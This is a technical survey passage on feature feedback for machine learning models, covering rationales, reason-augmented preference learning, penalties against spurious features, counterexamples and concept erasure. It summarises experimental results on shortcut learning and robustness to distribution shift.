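The first careful measurements of how much effort people spend on feature feedback come from text classification in the 2000s, before neural networks became the dominant method. They concern positive feedback.

Raghavan, Madani and Jones (2006), in *Active Learning with Feedback on Both Features and Instances*, asked people to judge whether individual words and phrases would help to sort documents by topic. Judging a word took 2.82 seconds on average, compared with 14.31 seconds for labelling a document. To check the answers, the researchers used the full labelled collection to find the 20 most informative words for each topic. People identified 65% of these, and 58% of the words they marked were on the list. The corresponding figures for a classifier trained on 50 labelled documents were 38% and 35%.

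People missed some useful words because they didn't know what the words meant. One participant did not mark "ct" as relevant to company earnings, and realised it stood for "cents" only after reading some of the documents. Another, with no background in finance, often confused reports on earnings with reports on acquisitions but still found 14 of the 20 useful words.

Raghavan and colleagues then used the answers to simulate training. In each round, the person labels one document and looks at ten words, and the program multiplies the values of the words they mark by ten so that the classifier gives them more weight. The scores below are F1, which combines the share of relevant documents that the classifier finds with the share of its finds that are relevant, and has a maximum of 1.

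| Topic | 7 documents | 7 documents and word feedback | 22 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball or hockey | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Company earnings | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Cars or motorcycles | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Middle East politics | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Hurricane Mitch | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.08 |

For the same number of labelled documents, word feedback helped on every topic. But judging ten words takes about 28 seconds, as long as labelling two documents. Seven rounds with word feedback can therefore take as long as labelling 21 documents, so the last two columns give the fairer comparison. Labelling extra documents worked slightly better than word feedback on four of the five topics. The exception was the hurricane, probably because so few news stories were about it that the classifier had hardly any positive examples.

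The comparison slightly understates the value of word feedback, because most of the useful words came up early and a sensible system would then stop asking. For cars and motorcycles, the word "car" came up in the first round 70% of the time. For Hurricane Mitch, asking about words after the tenth round brought little gain.

In *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) had people highlight the phrases that showed whether a film review was positive or negative. For each highlighted phrase, they made a copy of the review without it and trained the classifier to be less sure of its answer on the copy than on the original. A counterexample instead changes the forbidden part, which should make no difference to the answer.

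Labeling and highlighting a review took three of the four annotators in the timing study 1.6 to 2.4 times as long as labeling alone, and took the fourth 4.5 times as long. The highlights raised the accuracy of a classifier trained on 1,600 reviews from 88.5% to 92.2%.

If rationales double the time, the alternative is twice as many labels. The learning curve makes it possible to check this:

| Training reviews | No rationales | Rationales for half | Rationales for all |
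|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 86.9% | 89.2% | 89.3% |
| 1,600 | 88.5% | 91.7% | 92.2% |

With rationales, 800 reviews gave 89.3% accuracy, a little better than the 88.5% from 1,600 reviews without them. Highlighting only half of the 800 made the best use of annotation time. It gave 89.2% and took about as long as labelling 1,200 reviews. These differences are small for a test set of 200 reviews, and the time comparison depends on the annotator. Someone as slow as the fourth annotator could have labelled 3,600 reviews in the time it takes to label and highlight 800.

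The same figures give a rough estimate of how many plain labels a highlighted phrase is worth. Doubling the labels from 800 to 1,600 added 1.6 percentage points. If each further doubling added as much, which is optimistic because learning curves tend to flatten, it would take about 8,000 plain labels to reach 92.2%. A review with rationales would then be worth about five plain labels. The person who highlighted the training reviews marked an average of 8.55 phrases in each, so each phrase would be worth roughly half a label. The same calculation for 800 reviews gives about a fifth of a label per phrase.

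A classifier trained only on the highlighted phrases did worse than one trained on reviews with those phrases removed.

### Asking for the reason behind a preference

Many current systems learn from preferences, where a person sees two outputs and picks the better one. Developers use the choices to train a reward model, which gives each output a score r. In the standard version, the probability that a person prefers A to B is

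P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

A choice between two outputs carries at most one bit of information, and it doesn't reveal the reason. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, therefore also asked which feature was most responsible for the choice. They were teaching a simulated car to drive the way its user wanted, using seven features such as speed and distance from other cars. Picking one of seven features conveys up to 2.8 bits, so that answer can be worth nearly three comparisons.

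Ten people each answered 20 plain questions and 20 richer ones. When they compared the two resulting driving styles, they chose the one learned from the richer questions 74% of the time. In a pilot study, people also seemed to compare more accurately when they had to give a reason, perhaps because the program picked pairs that differed in only a few features and so were easier to compare. Basu and colleagues note that their method needs features that developers can explain to users.

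*Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) infers which features don't matter to people from the ones they mention. If someone says they prefer one mushroom to another for its colour and shape, the method assumes that weight doesn't matter. It then creates a new comparison by swapping the two mushrooms' weights and keeping the person's choice. Each mushroom has six features, so if the person mentions only one, the other five can be swapped in up to 31 combinations, each giving an extra comparison. People don't have to rule out features one at a time, because a single positive statement rules out all the features they leave unmentioned. Peng and colleagues decided against asking people directly for irrelevant features because the list could be long and would mostly repeat what the first answer implies.

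The method learned most efficiently when only one of the six features mattered. But if a person leaves out a feature that matters a little, the swapped comparisons teach the model that it doesn't matter at all.

The evidence on effort is weak. In a study of 36 people, those who gave a preference for every feature took longer than those who only compared mushrooms. Those who gave these preferences and also described the important features had the most work, yet they did not take significantly longer than those who only compared mushrooms. With 12 people in each group, this result may be due to chance.

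*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) contains the clearest test of a perfect shortcut. A simulated robot should pick up the larger of two cubes, and in training the larger cube is always red and the smaller one blue. The training comparisons therefore fit "prefer the larger cube" and "prefer the red cube" equally well. Each comparison also comes with a reason, "the cube is larger".

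Their method turns the reason into a direction in the space where the reward model represents the robot's behaviour. It splits each score into a part that lies along this direction, r∥, and a remainder, r⊥. One part of the loss trains r∥ to predict the person's choice. Another part is

(r⊥(A) − r⊥(B))²

which pushes the remainder to be the same for both options. The first amounts to "use size" and the second to "use nothing else to choose between these two".

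Hwang and colleagues tested the reward models with the colours swapped, where guessing gives 50%. A model trained on comparisons for this task alone ranked 54% of pairs correctly. Also training on a second task, in which the larger cube was blue, raised this to 60%, and adding the reasons raised it to 82%. Removing the negative half of the method, the term that equalises the remainder, lowered accuracy averaged over the two tasks from 87% to 73%. A simpler method that only rewarded agreement with the stated reason reached 62% on picking up the cube.

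Raising the number of comparisons from 200 to 2,000 per task barely helped the models that ignored the reasons. Models that used the reasons reached 91% accuracy at 2,000 comparisons. When Hwang and colleagues gave reasons for only a quarter of the usual 1,000 comparisons, accuracy was still 78%. Thus 1,000 comparisons with about 250 reasons per task gave higher accuracy than 2,000 comparisons without reasons. This is a best case, since a program generated all the preferences and the reasons were always correct.

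### Reasons written by a machine

Collecting reasons from people is expensive, so some researchers ask a language model to write them. In *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, Just, Jin and colleagues (2024) showed a model a question and two answers, told it which answer was preferred, and asked it to explain why. They then trained a language model on the preferences and, simultaneously, to produce the explanations.

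After training on 3,000 preference pairs with explanations, the model gave answers that beat the original model's about 60% of the time, as judged by GPT-4o. Ordinary preference training took about 9,000 pairs to do as well, so a pair with an explanation was worth about three without. The explanations also seemed to weaken a common shortcut, which is to write longer answers. In one of the two datasets, the preferred answers averaged 1,305 characters and the rejected ones 1,124. After ordinary training on this data, the model's answers averaged 2,066 characters, compared with 1,299 after training with explanations.

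Bad explanations made the trained model much worse. When Just and colleagues shuffled the explanations so that each went with the wrong pair of answers, the resulting model won less than 1% of comparisons against one trained on the proper explanations. When they reversed the meaning of the explanations, the resulting model won 10% of comparisons. The models in these experiments were small, with up to eight billion parameters.

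*RationalRewards* (2026) applies the same idea to image generation. A large teacher model is given two images and the human preference between them, and writes a rationale for that preference. A second model then learns to produce both a rationale and a preference without being given the human's choice. This second model serves as the reward model.

A rationale written this way may not be the person's actual reason. If a person prefers a large red cube to a small blue one, a teacher model given only that preference could justify it by size or by colour. Its rationale can correct a shortcut only if it adds information that the comparison lacks, such as general knowledge about what people usually want. Just and colleagues did not ask people for their reasons, and in their main experiments the model being trained wrote its own explanations, so the saving they found must come from knowledge that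 the model already had.

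## Does feature feedback make models more reliable on new data?

A model that relies on a shortcut can still score well on test data that contains the same shortcut, so the benefit of feature feedback should appear mainly when the data changes. Katakkar and colleagues tested this in 2021 on BERT and ELECTRA, two language models that are tiny by current standards. They trained the models on 1,200 of the film reviews with highlighted phrases collected by Zaidan and colleagues. They then tested them on data from the same collection and from several other sources, including tweets, Amazon product reviews and Yelp restaurant reviews.

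They used the highlights in two ways. In the joint method, one model learns to predict both the label and the highlights. In the extraction method, one model picks out the important passages and another classifies the review from those passages alone. These are ELECTRA's accuracies, averaged over five runs:

| Test data | Labels only | Joint method | Extraction method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same collection | 93.2% | 91.8% | 93.1% |
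| Tweets | 67.5% | 72.5% | 66.7% |
| Amazon reviews | 72.8% | 75.5% | 84.2% |
| Yelp reviews | 79.0% | 84.6% | 94.7% |

The feedback did not improve ELECTRA's accuracy on familiar reviews, but on Yelp the extraction method removed three quarters of the model's errors. BERT's results were less consistent. Extraction raised its accuracy on Amazon reviews from 78.1% to 92.3%, while the joint method slightly lowered its accuracy on Yelp. Highlights on a quarter of the reviews were often enough. With the joint method, ELECTRA then scored 84.5% on Yelp, almost the same as with highlights on all of them.

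The same methods failed on natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. Katakkar and colleagues trained on 6,318 sentence pairs with highlighted words. On pairs from a broader collection, ELECTRA's F1 score fell from 86.5 to 81.9 with the joint method and to 77.1 with extraction. BERT's scores with the joint method stayed within normal variation between runs.

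Their explanation is that individual words matter in classifying film reviews but not in the inference task. "Amazing" is praise in almost any review, but a word like "outdoors" can support one conclusion and contradict another. Annotators highlighted 21% of the vocabulary at least once in the film reviews and 80% in the inference data, so their feedback ruled out very little in the inference task.

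This explanation is incomplete, because the useful words didn't carry over well to the Amazon reviews. Only 46% of the highlighted words appeared there, and only 48% of those were still associated with the same label, about what chance would give. The gain on Amazon may have come more from what the highlights left out, such as plot summaries and actors' names.

The inference highlights may also have strengthened a shortcut. Two sentences share more words when one implies the other, so a model can guess the answer by counting shared words. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average overlap was 0.25 for implications and 0.16 for contradictions. Among the highlighted words alone, the figures were 0.30 and 0.09, so word overlap is a clearer clue for a model that learns to concentrate on the highlights.

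### "Ignore this" or "look at that"?

In *Impact of Feedback Type on Explanatory Interactive Learning*, Hagos, Curran and Mac Namee (2022) compared positive feedback, such as highlights, with negative feedback. They added a bright square to a random corner of each picture in Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. They trained one network with masks marking the squares as areas to ignore and another with masks marking the clothes as areas to focus on. A third had only the labels.

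"Ignore this" feedback produced better heat maps, with an overlap with the clothes of 0.65, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.44 for "look at that" feedback and 0.27 for labels only. But classification accuracy was lower with either kind of feedback (85.5% and 85.2%) than without any (87.7%).

The gap between 85.5% and 85.2% is 33 pictures out of 10,000, with one network of each kind, so it could easily be chance. A bigger problem is that the squares did hardly any harm, and feedback can't fix a shortcut that the model barely uses. In a similar experiment by Friedrich and colleagues, a network trained on the same clothing pictures without squares scored 89.1%, only slightly more than Hagos and colleagues' network scored with squares and no feedback. Still, the test shows that a mask can improve the heat map a lot while making the answers slightly worse.

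Friedrich and colleagues used squares whose shade gave away the type of clothing in training but not in testing, and this did real damage. These are their accuracies on the test pictures, averaged over five runs:

| Training | Clothing | Digits |
|---|---|---|
| No squares in the data | 89.1% | 98.8% |
| Squares, labels only | 58.3% | 78.9% |
| "Look at that" (HINT) | 58.2% | 96.6% |
| "Ignore this" (gradient penalty) | 89.4% | 98.8% |
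| Counterexamples | 87.7% | 98.9% |

HINT, which rewards a network for responding to the regions people consider important but doesn't discourage it from using the square, brought no improvement on the clothes. "Ignore this" feedback restored all the lost accuracy, though the result depended on the type of attribution. Accuracy on the clothes was only 78.6% when the penalty used Grad-CAM heat maps instead of input gradients.

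These squares are an ideal case for negative feedback. They are small, they never overlap with the object, and the masks are perfect.

### Do the annotations matter at all?

An improvement after feature feedback doesn't prove that the model learned anything from the feedback. *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) found this in visual question answering (VQA), where a model answers questions about a picture. These models often guess from the question alone. If most bananas in the training data are yellow, for example, a model can answer "yellow" without looking at the picture. The VQA-CP benchmark exposes such guessing because the common answers in its training data differ from those in its test data.

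Two methods, HINT and SCR, had raised accuracy on this benchmark by eight to ten points, apparently by making models use the right part of the picture. SCR penalises a model if an unimportant region influences the correct answer more than an important one does. Shrestha and colleagues retrained models using both methods with the human importance scores reversed, so that the least relevant regions counted as the most relevant, and separately with random scores.

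| Annotations | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| Human | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Reversed | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random | 48.1% | 49.1% |

The annotations made no difference. Shrestha and colleagues argue that the extra training made the model fit the training data less closely, so it relied less on guessing the answer from the question. Accuracy on the training data dropped from 84.0% to 73.9% with HINT and 75.9% with SCR. On a version of the benchmark where the common answers stay the same between training and testing, so guessing still works, accuracy fell from 64.4% to 61.3% with either method. They then got the same benefit without annotations by adding a term to the loss that pushes the score of every possible answer towards zero. Applying it to 1% of the training data gave 48.9% accuracy.

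Even with human annotations, the models mostly relied on the wrong regions. The region that most influenced the answer was among the three most relevant in only 30% of HINT's correct answers and 20% of SCR's.

The experiment is weaker evidence against negative feature feedback than it looks. The annotations marked regions of the picture, but the shortcut was in the wording of the question, and the model received no feedback against using it. Still, the experiment means that any claim about feature feedback needs a control with random annotations.

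Poor data may have hidden some of the benefit too. *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024) points out that the tests include questions whose relevant object is missing from the model's input, so guidance could not help with them. Annotations can also be wrong. In one popular dataset, matching objects by position marked an average of 5.4 objects per question as relevant, but matching by meaning marked only 2.6.

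Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VISFIS*, did run the control, and their method passed it. They train a model to meet four demands besides getting the answer right:

- It should answer correctly when it sees only the relevant objects.
- It should be unsure when it sees only the irrelevant ones.
- Its attributions for irrelevant objects should be close to zero.
- Its attributions overall should match the human annotations.

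They tested it on three datasets, each with a shifted test set in which the mix of questions differed from training. CLEVR-XAI contains computer-generated scenes with exact annotations, and the other two contain ordinary photographs. These are the accuracies on the shifted data:

| Dataset | Labels only | Best method without annotations | VISFIS | VISFIS, random annotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
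| CLEVR-XAI | 36.8% | 39.1% | 43.8% | 33.3% |
| GQA | 31.8% | 31.8% | 34.9% | 29.9% |
| VQA-HAT | 28.8% | 29.3% | 31.2% | 27.5% |

Human annotations helped on all three, by up to 4.7 points over the best method without them, and the model did worse with random annotations than with none. So feature feedback can help because of its content. The gains were modest, though, and smaller with a better model. LXMERT, which scored 73.8% on the shifted CLEVR-XAI data without feedback, gained 1.1 points.

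The two positive demands also helped more than the two negative ones. When each was used alone, matching the human annotations added 4.8 points on CLEVR-XAI and answering from the relevant objects added 4.1. Ignoring irrelevant objects added 2.1, and being unsure without the relevant ones added 1.5. This is the reverse of the result with the clothes, probably because no object in these pictures was the shortcut.

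### Good reasons and good answers

Ying and colleagues also tested whether models are more often correct when their explanations resemble human ones. They sorted about four million predictions by how faithful the explanation was. To measure this, they removed or kept the parts marked as important and checked how the model's confidence changed. Among the most faithful explanations, the model's answer was correct about 90% of the time when the explanation matched the human annotation best, and about 12.5% of the time when it matched worst. Among the least faithful, the match with the human annotation had almost no relation to accuracy. These correlations don't prove that better explanations caused better answers, but they suggest that training a model to produce heat maps that people agree with is pointless if the heat maps don't reflect what the model computes.

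Ying and colleagues tested whether three "right reason" scores, measured on familiar data, could help predict how well a large set of models would do on new data. Ordinary accuracy on familiar data had a correlation of 0.863 with accuracy on shifted data. Adding the "right reason" scores lowered the correlation slightly, to 0.852. The score for ignoring irrelevant objects had a correlation of only 0.157 on its own.

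This is awkward for the whole approach, because a developer can't confirm that feedback has worked by checking how the model responds to the forbidden features on familiar data. However, the result comes from one kind of shift, in which the mix of questions changes. A score for ignoring hospital tags might be a much better predictor of how a model does at a hospital with different tags.

### Results for newer penalties

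R4, the method that penalises the largest gradient near each training example, has the most extensive recent results. Ghitu and colleagues tested it in 2025 on six datasets. The table gives accuracy on the group where the model does worst, such as one digit or one kind of skin image. The last column shows whichever of R4's three versions did best.

| Dataset | Shortcut | Labels only | Gradient penalty | Best earlier method | Best R4 version |
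|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy MNIST | Grey square | 22.4% | 85.4% | 88.1% | 94.7% |
| Decoy DERM | Coloured square | 48.4% | 68.3% | 70.8% | 78.1% |
| Decoy IMDB | Added name | 0.1% | 64.7% | 68.6% | 83.0% |
| ISIC skin lesions | Coloured patches on the skin | 51.7% | 63.0% | 70.9% | 78.2% |
| Plant leaves | Gel around the leaf | 52.5% | 64.8% | 76.0% | 82.3% |

The skin lesion and leaf datasets are the most informative because nobody added their shortcuts deliberately. About half of the harmless lesions had a coloured patch next to them, so a network could use the patch as a sign that there was no cancer. The plain gradient penalty improved accuracy on the worst group but lowered average accuracy from 82.0% to 72.5%. Rand-R4, the version that tries random changes, improved both, raising average accuracy to 87.3%.

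Choosing the best version of R4 after seeing the results makes the method look better than it is. Rand-R4 came first on the skin lesions, but on the leaves it scored 66.5%, well below the best earlier method, and its results there varied enormously between runs. Cert-R4, the version with a guaranteed bound, was more dependable, but its accuracy fell quickly when Ghitu and colleagues changed the number of layers in the network.

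The sixth dataset, Salient ImageNet, contains ordinary photographs. The measure was how strongly the model responds to the object compared with the background. Adv-R4 raised this score from 48.5 to 68.5 without losing accuracy, but it is a "right reason" score, not a test on shifted data.

Ghitu and colleagues say that annotating 20% of the training examples is enough. The best evidence comes from Cert-R4 on Decoy MNIST, where accuracy on the worst digit hardly changed as they removed masks and collapsed only when none were left. Cert-R4 used no weight decay there, so its accuracy must have come from the masks. It is doubtful that the same is true of the older methods.

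The quality of the masks mattered more than the quantity. Ghitu and colleagues deliberately made masks too small, made them too large, moved them slightly or moved them far away. Masks that were too small did little harm. Masks that were too large did the most, because they also kept the model from using part of what it needed. When it's unclear where a shortcut ends, it is therefore safer to draw the mask too small than too large. These tests all had one known shortcut, and a model might respond to a mask by switching to another shortcut.

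### Examples that break the correlation

Developers could instead spend the same effort finding examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, such as pneumonia patients with the "healthy" hospital's tag. They can then give these examples more weight in training. Group DRO does this by increasing the weight of whichever group has the highest loss. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains only the network's last layer, on a small set with equal numbers of examples from every group.

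These methods work well when such examples are plentiful. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) finds that balancing the groups consistently improves accuracy on the worst-performing group, even when only some examples have group labels. On a dataset of celebrity faces, discarding examples from the larger groups worked better than repeating or reweighting examples from the smaller ones. Repeating and reweighting can make accuracy collapse during training.

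People can also write the examples. In a film review, an annotator might change "wonderful" to "dreadful" and leave everything else alone, including the director's name. The name then appears in both a positive and a negative review, so it stops predicting the label. *Improving Classifier Robustness through Active Generation of Pairwise Counterfactuals* (2023) used a text generator to edit the texts and a second classifier to label most of them. People labelled only 10% of the edited texts, and errors on reviews and tweets from new sources fell by 14–21%.

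Natural language inference was again harder. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, found that models trained on edited sentence pairs generalized no better than models trained on the same number of ordinary pairs, and sometimes worse. Highlights and edited examples both helped with opinions in reviews but failed on inference, which suggests that the task matters more than which of the two kinds of feedback is used.

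The most useful recent comparison is by Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. They deliberately made correlation-breaking examples scarce. Most of their datasets had 800 training images, and each group that broke the correlation had only eight. They started from the same biased network each time and corrected it with five methods, including these four:

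- Group DRO
- DFR
- a penalty on the network's response to the shortcut, which they represented as a direction in its activations
- counterexamples from an image generator

The generator changes an image just enough to flip the network's answer. A teacher then says whether the correct answer has changed too, without having to name the feature the network relied on. If the correct answer hasn't changed, the network must have been relying on something irrelevant, and the new image goes into the training data with its original label.

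The table gives accuracy averaged over the four combinations of class and shortcut, so a model that relies only on the shortcut gets about 50%. Four of the datasets came in two versions, and the individual rows show results for the version with the stronger correlation.

| Task and shortcut | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | Penalty | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square; background | 51.1% | 52.1% | 61.3% | 79.6% | 94.5% |
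| Smiling; watermark | 51.3% | 57.5% | 56.3% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair; gender | 72.7% | 73.1% | 73.0% | 74.5% | 79.1% |
| Cancer in tissue; hospital's colour tint | 55.3% | 63.2% | 72.6% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| Maturity of ovarian follicles; size | 72.5% | 82.7% | 79.2% | 79.8% | 83.9% |
| Average of all nine versions | 64.7% | 68.8% | 71.3% | 78.9% | 84.1% |

The penalty, DFR and Group DRO all used the same annotations, which recorded whether each image contained the shortcut. So for the same human effort, telling the network what to ignore worked better on average than giving extra weight to eight rare examples. DFR was at a disadvantage because it normally uses fresh images, and here it had to reuse ones that most of the networks had already memorised.

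This can change when there are more examples. In the follicle data, the smallest group had 93 training images instead of eight, and DFR beat the penalty by 2.9 points. This is weak evidence because the test set had only about 150 images, but it fits the earlier successes of DFR and Group DRO with hundreds of images per group. If no example breaks the correlation, neither DFR nor Group DRO can be used.

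Counterexamples did best in six of the nine versions, but they also took the most work. The teacher had to judge four generated images for every original, or about 4,000 in most of the datasets. In the experiment the teacher was another network, trained on balanced data that the other methods never saw. A human expert would need many hours, and might find some of the generated images hard to judge.

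The two methods with the highest averages were not the most dependable. In the other version of the tissue data, the penalty and the counterexamples did not help, while DFR raised accuracy from 75.4% to 81.8%. Group DRO and the fifth method, which removes the shortcut's direction from the activations, improved all nine versions, but usually by less. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) similarly says that existing methods succeed only partly, often lower overall accuracy, and vary a great deal between datasets and types of shortcut.

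Labelling the shortcut by machine was unreliable too. Delzer and Bender grouped images by the similarity of their heat maps, hoping this would separate out the images where the network used the shortcut. In four of the nine versions, including both with gender as the shortcut, the groups were too poor to use. On the follicles, the network trained with the penalty and these labels scored 68.8%, worse than the uncorrected network.

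The settings, such as the strength of the penalty, were also hard to choose reliably. Delzer and Bender picked the ones that did best on validation images, but in most datasets each rare group had only two validation images, so its accuracy could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Anyone who uses feature feedback because correlation-breaking examples are scarce will have the same problem. The feedback can replace those examples during training, but a developer still needs some of them to check whether it worked.

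## What happens when the forbidden feature has substitutes?

Most tests of negative feedback plant one shortcut and forbid it, but real data usually contains several. In the hospital X-rays, for example, most regions of the image could reveal which hospital it came from, even without the metal token. Forbidding some features doesn't make the model prefer the right feature to a shortcut that isn't forbidden.

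### Nine shortcuts and one legitimate feature

The earlier two-feature example extends to any number of shortcuts. Suppose the model computes

f = w₀x₀ + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ

The correct answer is always x₀, and each of the n shortcuts equals x₀ in every training case. As before, any weights that sum to 1 fit the labels perfectly, and a very light weight decay gives every feature the same weight, 1/(n + 1).

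Banning r shortcuts sets their weights to zero. The weights of the other n − r + 1 features must still sum to 1, so the legitimate feature gets

w₀ = 1/(n − r + 1)

and each shortcut that is still allowed gets the same. With nine shortcuts and a correct answer of 1, this gives:

| Shortcuts banned | Weight on the legitimate feature | Output if one allowed shortcut reverses | Output if all allowed shortcuts reverse |
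|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 1 | none left | none left |

The first five bans add only 0.1 to the legitimate feature's weight, and the last one adds 0.5. Each ban helps if all the remaining shortcuts reverse together. But if only one reverses, the earlier bans make things worse, because they gave that shortcut more weight.

The positive instruction "use only x₀" rules out all nine shortcuts, so the weight reaches 1 after one statement, however many shortcuts there are. The word "only" is essential, and HINT failed on the clothing pictures without it. Someone also has to be able to specify x₀, which for pneumonia means recognising the disease in the lung.

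*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) analyses a more general version of this model. The formula above assumes that all features are the same size, that they always agree in training, that training favours small weights and that each ban works completely. If the sizes differ, each feature's share of the output is proportional to the square of its size. A legitimate feature alongside one shortcut twice its size therefore supplies a fifth of the output.

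The result changes more if the shortcuts are only partly correlated with the answer. The features then disagree in some training cases, and these cases determine how much weight each feature gets. Suppose the features make errors independently and the model is a logistic regression, a standard linear classifier. A feature of size 1 that matches the answer with probability p then gets the weight ln(p/(1 − p)). This is 4.60 for a legitimate feature that is right 99% of the time and 2.20 for a shortcut that is right 90% of the time.

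Banning one of these shortcuts leaves the other weights unchanged. The remaining shortcuts can't overturn a correct legitimate feature once their combined weight is less than 4.60. Two of them add up to 4.39, so banning seven of the nine is enough. The bans lower accuracy on familiar data, because the shortcuts often gave the right answer in the 1% of cases where the legitimate feature was wrong.

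### Suppressing one shortcut at a time

In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) named the problem after the arcade game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up. They built the UrbanCars dataset by pasting cars onto city or country backgrounds and adding a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The task is to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In training, the background and the object each match the car 95% of the time.

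The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy a network loses when one or both of these clues are misleading. Group DRO, which gives extra weight to the group where the network performs worst, needs labels for the shortcut.

| Training | Accuracy on familiar data | Loss from background | Loss from object | Loss from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6% | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO, background labels | 96.0% | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
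| Group DRO, object labels | 95.7% | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO, both labels | 91.6% | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7% | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

Correcting for the background more than doubled the loss from a misleading object, and correcting for the object doubled the loss from a misleading background. Either correction still helped when the background and the object were both misleading.

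Li and colleagues' own method, Last Layer Ensemble, alters one known shortcut at a time, for example by swapping backgrounds, and trains a separate final layer on each kind of altered image. Another classifier then sets how much weight each final layer gets for a new image. The method doesn't need a label for every image, but it needs a complete list of the types of shortcut and a way to alter each one.

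Such lists can miss things even in familiar data. Li and colleagues found that many pictures of cartons in ImageNet, one of the most widely used image collections, have a watermark in Chinese characters. When they added a similar watermark to all the test images, a standard network's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. They also report that training against the texture shortcut made networks rely more on the watermark, but the evidence is weak. The watermark's effect on the carton class rose from 30 to 36 percentage points, a difference of three of the 50 carton pictures in the test set.

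The loss from the second shortcut can grow even if the network gives that shortcut no more weight. Suppose the car type has a weight of 2.20 and the background and the object have 2.94 each. If the background is misleading and the object is not, the total is 2.20 − 2.94 + 2.94 = 2.20, and the answer is right. Without the object, the total is −0.74 and the answer is wrong. The background's weight is the same, but the object no longer cancels out its error. Alavi proves that in this model an extra ban can lower accuracy on particular groups of images but never lowers accuracy on the worst group.

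Neural networks mostly behaved as this analysis predicts. Alavi trained networks to tell cats from dogs in small pictures with four artificial shortcuts: a corner patch, a tint, a border and a faint pattern. Ordinary training gave 99.2% accuracy on familiar pictures and 0% on the worst group. Randomising all four shortcuts raised accuracy on the worst group to 70.9%, close to the roughly 73% that is possible using the animals alone. In a version with eight shortcuts, randomising four of them lowered accuracy by 42.4 percentage points on pictures where only some of the other four were misleading.

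Substitutes also make shortcuts harder to detect. With eight shortcuts, changing one rarely altered the answer, because the other seven still supported the same answer. In three of five runs, a test based on changed answers found no shortcuts. A test based on changes in the network's score, which changes even when the answer stays the same, found all eight.

Mistakes in the counterexamples do more damage when the list of forbidden features is incomplete. Suppose an image editor is supposed to replace only the background but also replaces a city car with a country car, while the label stays the same. In the equal-weight model, fitting the original picture requires the remaining shortcut weights plus the legitimate weight to equal 1. Fitting the bad edit requires the remaining shortcut weights minus the legitimate weight to equal 1, so the legitimate weight must be zero. In photographs of birds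 with two shortcuts, Alavi randomised only the background and let 5% of the edits replace the bird with one of the wrong class. Accuracy on the worst group fell from 93.4% to 63.4%.

### Finding the rest of the list

Alavi's method is designed to build the list from the model's mistakes. It compares images that the model misclassifies or classifies with low confidence with those it classifies correctly with the highest confidence, and a language model uses the differences to suggest possible shortcuts. The method then edits each suspected feature in the images, checks whether the model's score changes and retrains the model on the edited images. On UrbanCars, this raised accuracy on the worst group from 20.0% to 94.1%, compared with 86.9% for the best method that used group labels.

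That result used editing tools made for the benchmark, so the program chose from a short list that contained the right answers. When an image generator made the edits instead, accuracy on the worst group was 72.0%. On celebrity faces, where gender is a shortcut for hair colour, worst-group accuracy was 42.8%, slightly below the 44.8% from ordinary training. The program usually named the right shortcut, but the generator often failed to change it.

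A small, clean dataset can partly replace a list of forbidden features. In *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025) trained a "teacher" network on a small, curated set of images. A "student" network then learned from the full, biased dataset while matching the teacher's predictions at several layers. In many cases, the student did about as well as a network trained on data without the shortcut. This method doesn't require anyone to label shortcuts throughout the full dataset, but whoever chooses the teacher's images still has to keep shortcuts out of them.

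### Erasing a concept from the activations

Another way to avoid listing every clue to a concept is to remove the concept itself from the network's activations. This requires examples labelled with the concept, such as "has a chest drain", but nobody has to know which pixels reveal it.

*LEACE* (2023) proves that a linear classifier can learn nothing useful about a concept exactly when the average activations are the same for every value of the concept. A linear classifier's average score for a group is its score at the group's average activation, so equal averages give every group the same average score. No linear classifier can then achieve a lower expected loss than one that gives every example the same score.

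The paper's method, also called LEACE, makes the group averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible. It rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, removes the direction along which the averages differ, and undoes the rescaling. For a concept with two values, this removes only one direction.

Two groups can have the same average activation and still be easy to tell apart. If the activation is −1 or 1, equally often, for people with a drain and 0 for everyone else, both groups average zero. A standard linear classifier, such as logistic regression, would learn nothing from the activation, but squaring it separates the groups perfectly. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives an example in which a curved boundary still separates two groups after LEACE.

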